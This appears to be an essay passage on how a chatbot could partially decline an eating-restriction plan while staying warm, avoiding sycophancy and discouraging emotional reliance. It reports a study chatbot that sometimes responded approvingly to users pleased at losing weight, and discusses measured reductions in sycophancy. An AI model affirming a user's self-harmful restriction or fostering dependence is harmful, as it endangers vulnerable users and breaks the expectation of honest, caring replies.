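A critic could say that a partial decline is just a kinder way of accommodating the illness. The woman gets a patient listener who never makes her eat, and she may feel better about restricting after each conversation. WellnessBot's replies give this worry some support. Its designers built it to help people recover, but Choi and colleagues report that it sometimes reacted inappropriately when users were satisfied at losing weight, and that they chose not to correct such replies until the study was over.

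The chatbot can reduce this risk by being warm towards her but not towards the restriction. It can say that calm matters to her, but it shouldn't admire how she gets it. It should also give the same answer about the plan after 20 friendly messages as it gave at the start. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. That is encouraging, but a model could agree less often overall and still go along with a goal that looks like self-discipline, so developers would need to test long conversations about food specifically.

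She might also come to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety risk. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* describes this reliance as an unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's models should respond by encouraging contact with real people and professional help.

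WellnessBot's users showed no sign of growing reliance, as the number of messages they sent had no significant trend for 21 of them and fell for the other five. But ten days is too short to be reassuring, and the researchers paid participants about $75 each. Someone who has told nobody that she restricts her eating may at first have no other support for the chatbot to replace, but confiding in it could relieve her just enough that she never tells anyone else.

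For this reason, the example conversation keeps returning to other people, such as the choir friend and the doctor. A chatbot should also not claim to miss her or make her feel guilty about leaving. But if it tells her to talk to someone else every time she confides in it, it is again only redirecting her, as it would by referring her to a helpline, and she may stop confiding in it. It could instead listen for a while and then ask who else knows.

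Some users who want only the plan will leave however well the chatbot declines, and it shouldn't try to keep them by handing over part of the plan. A partial decline takes a few seconds longer to read than a bare refusal. Even a user who leaves after the first reply has seen an honest reason for the refusal and a question that didn't accuse her of anything. If she stays long enough to threaten to go elsewhere, she also learns when to see a doctor.
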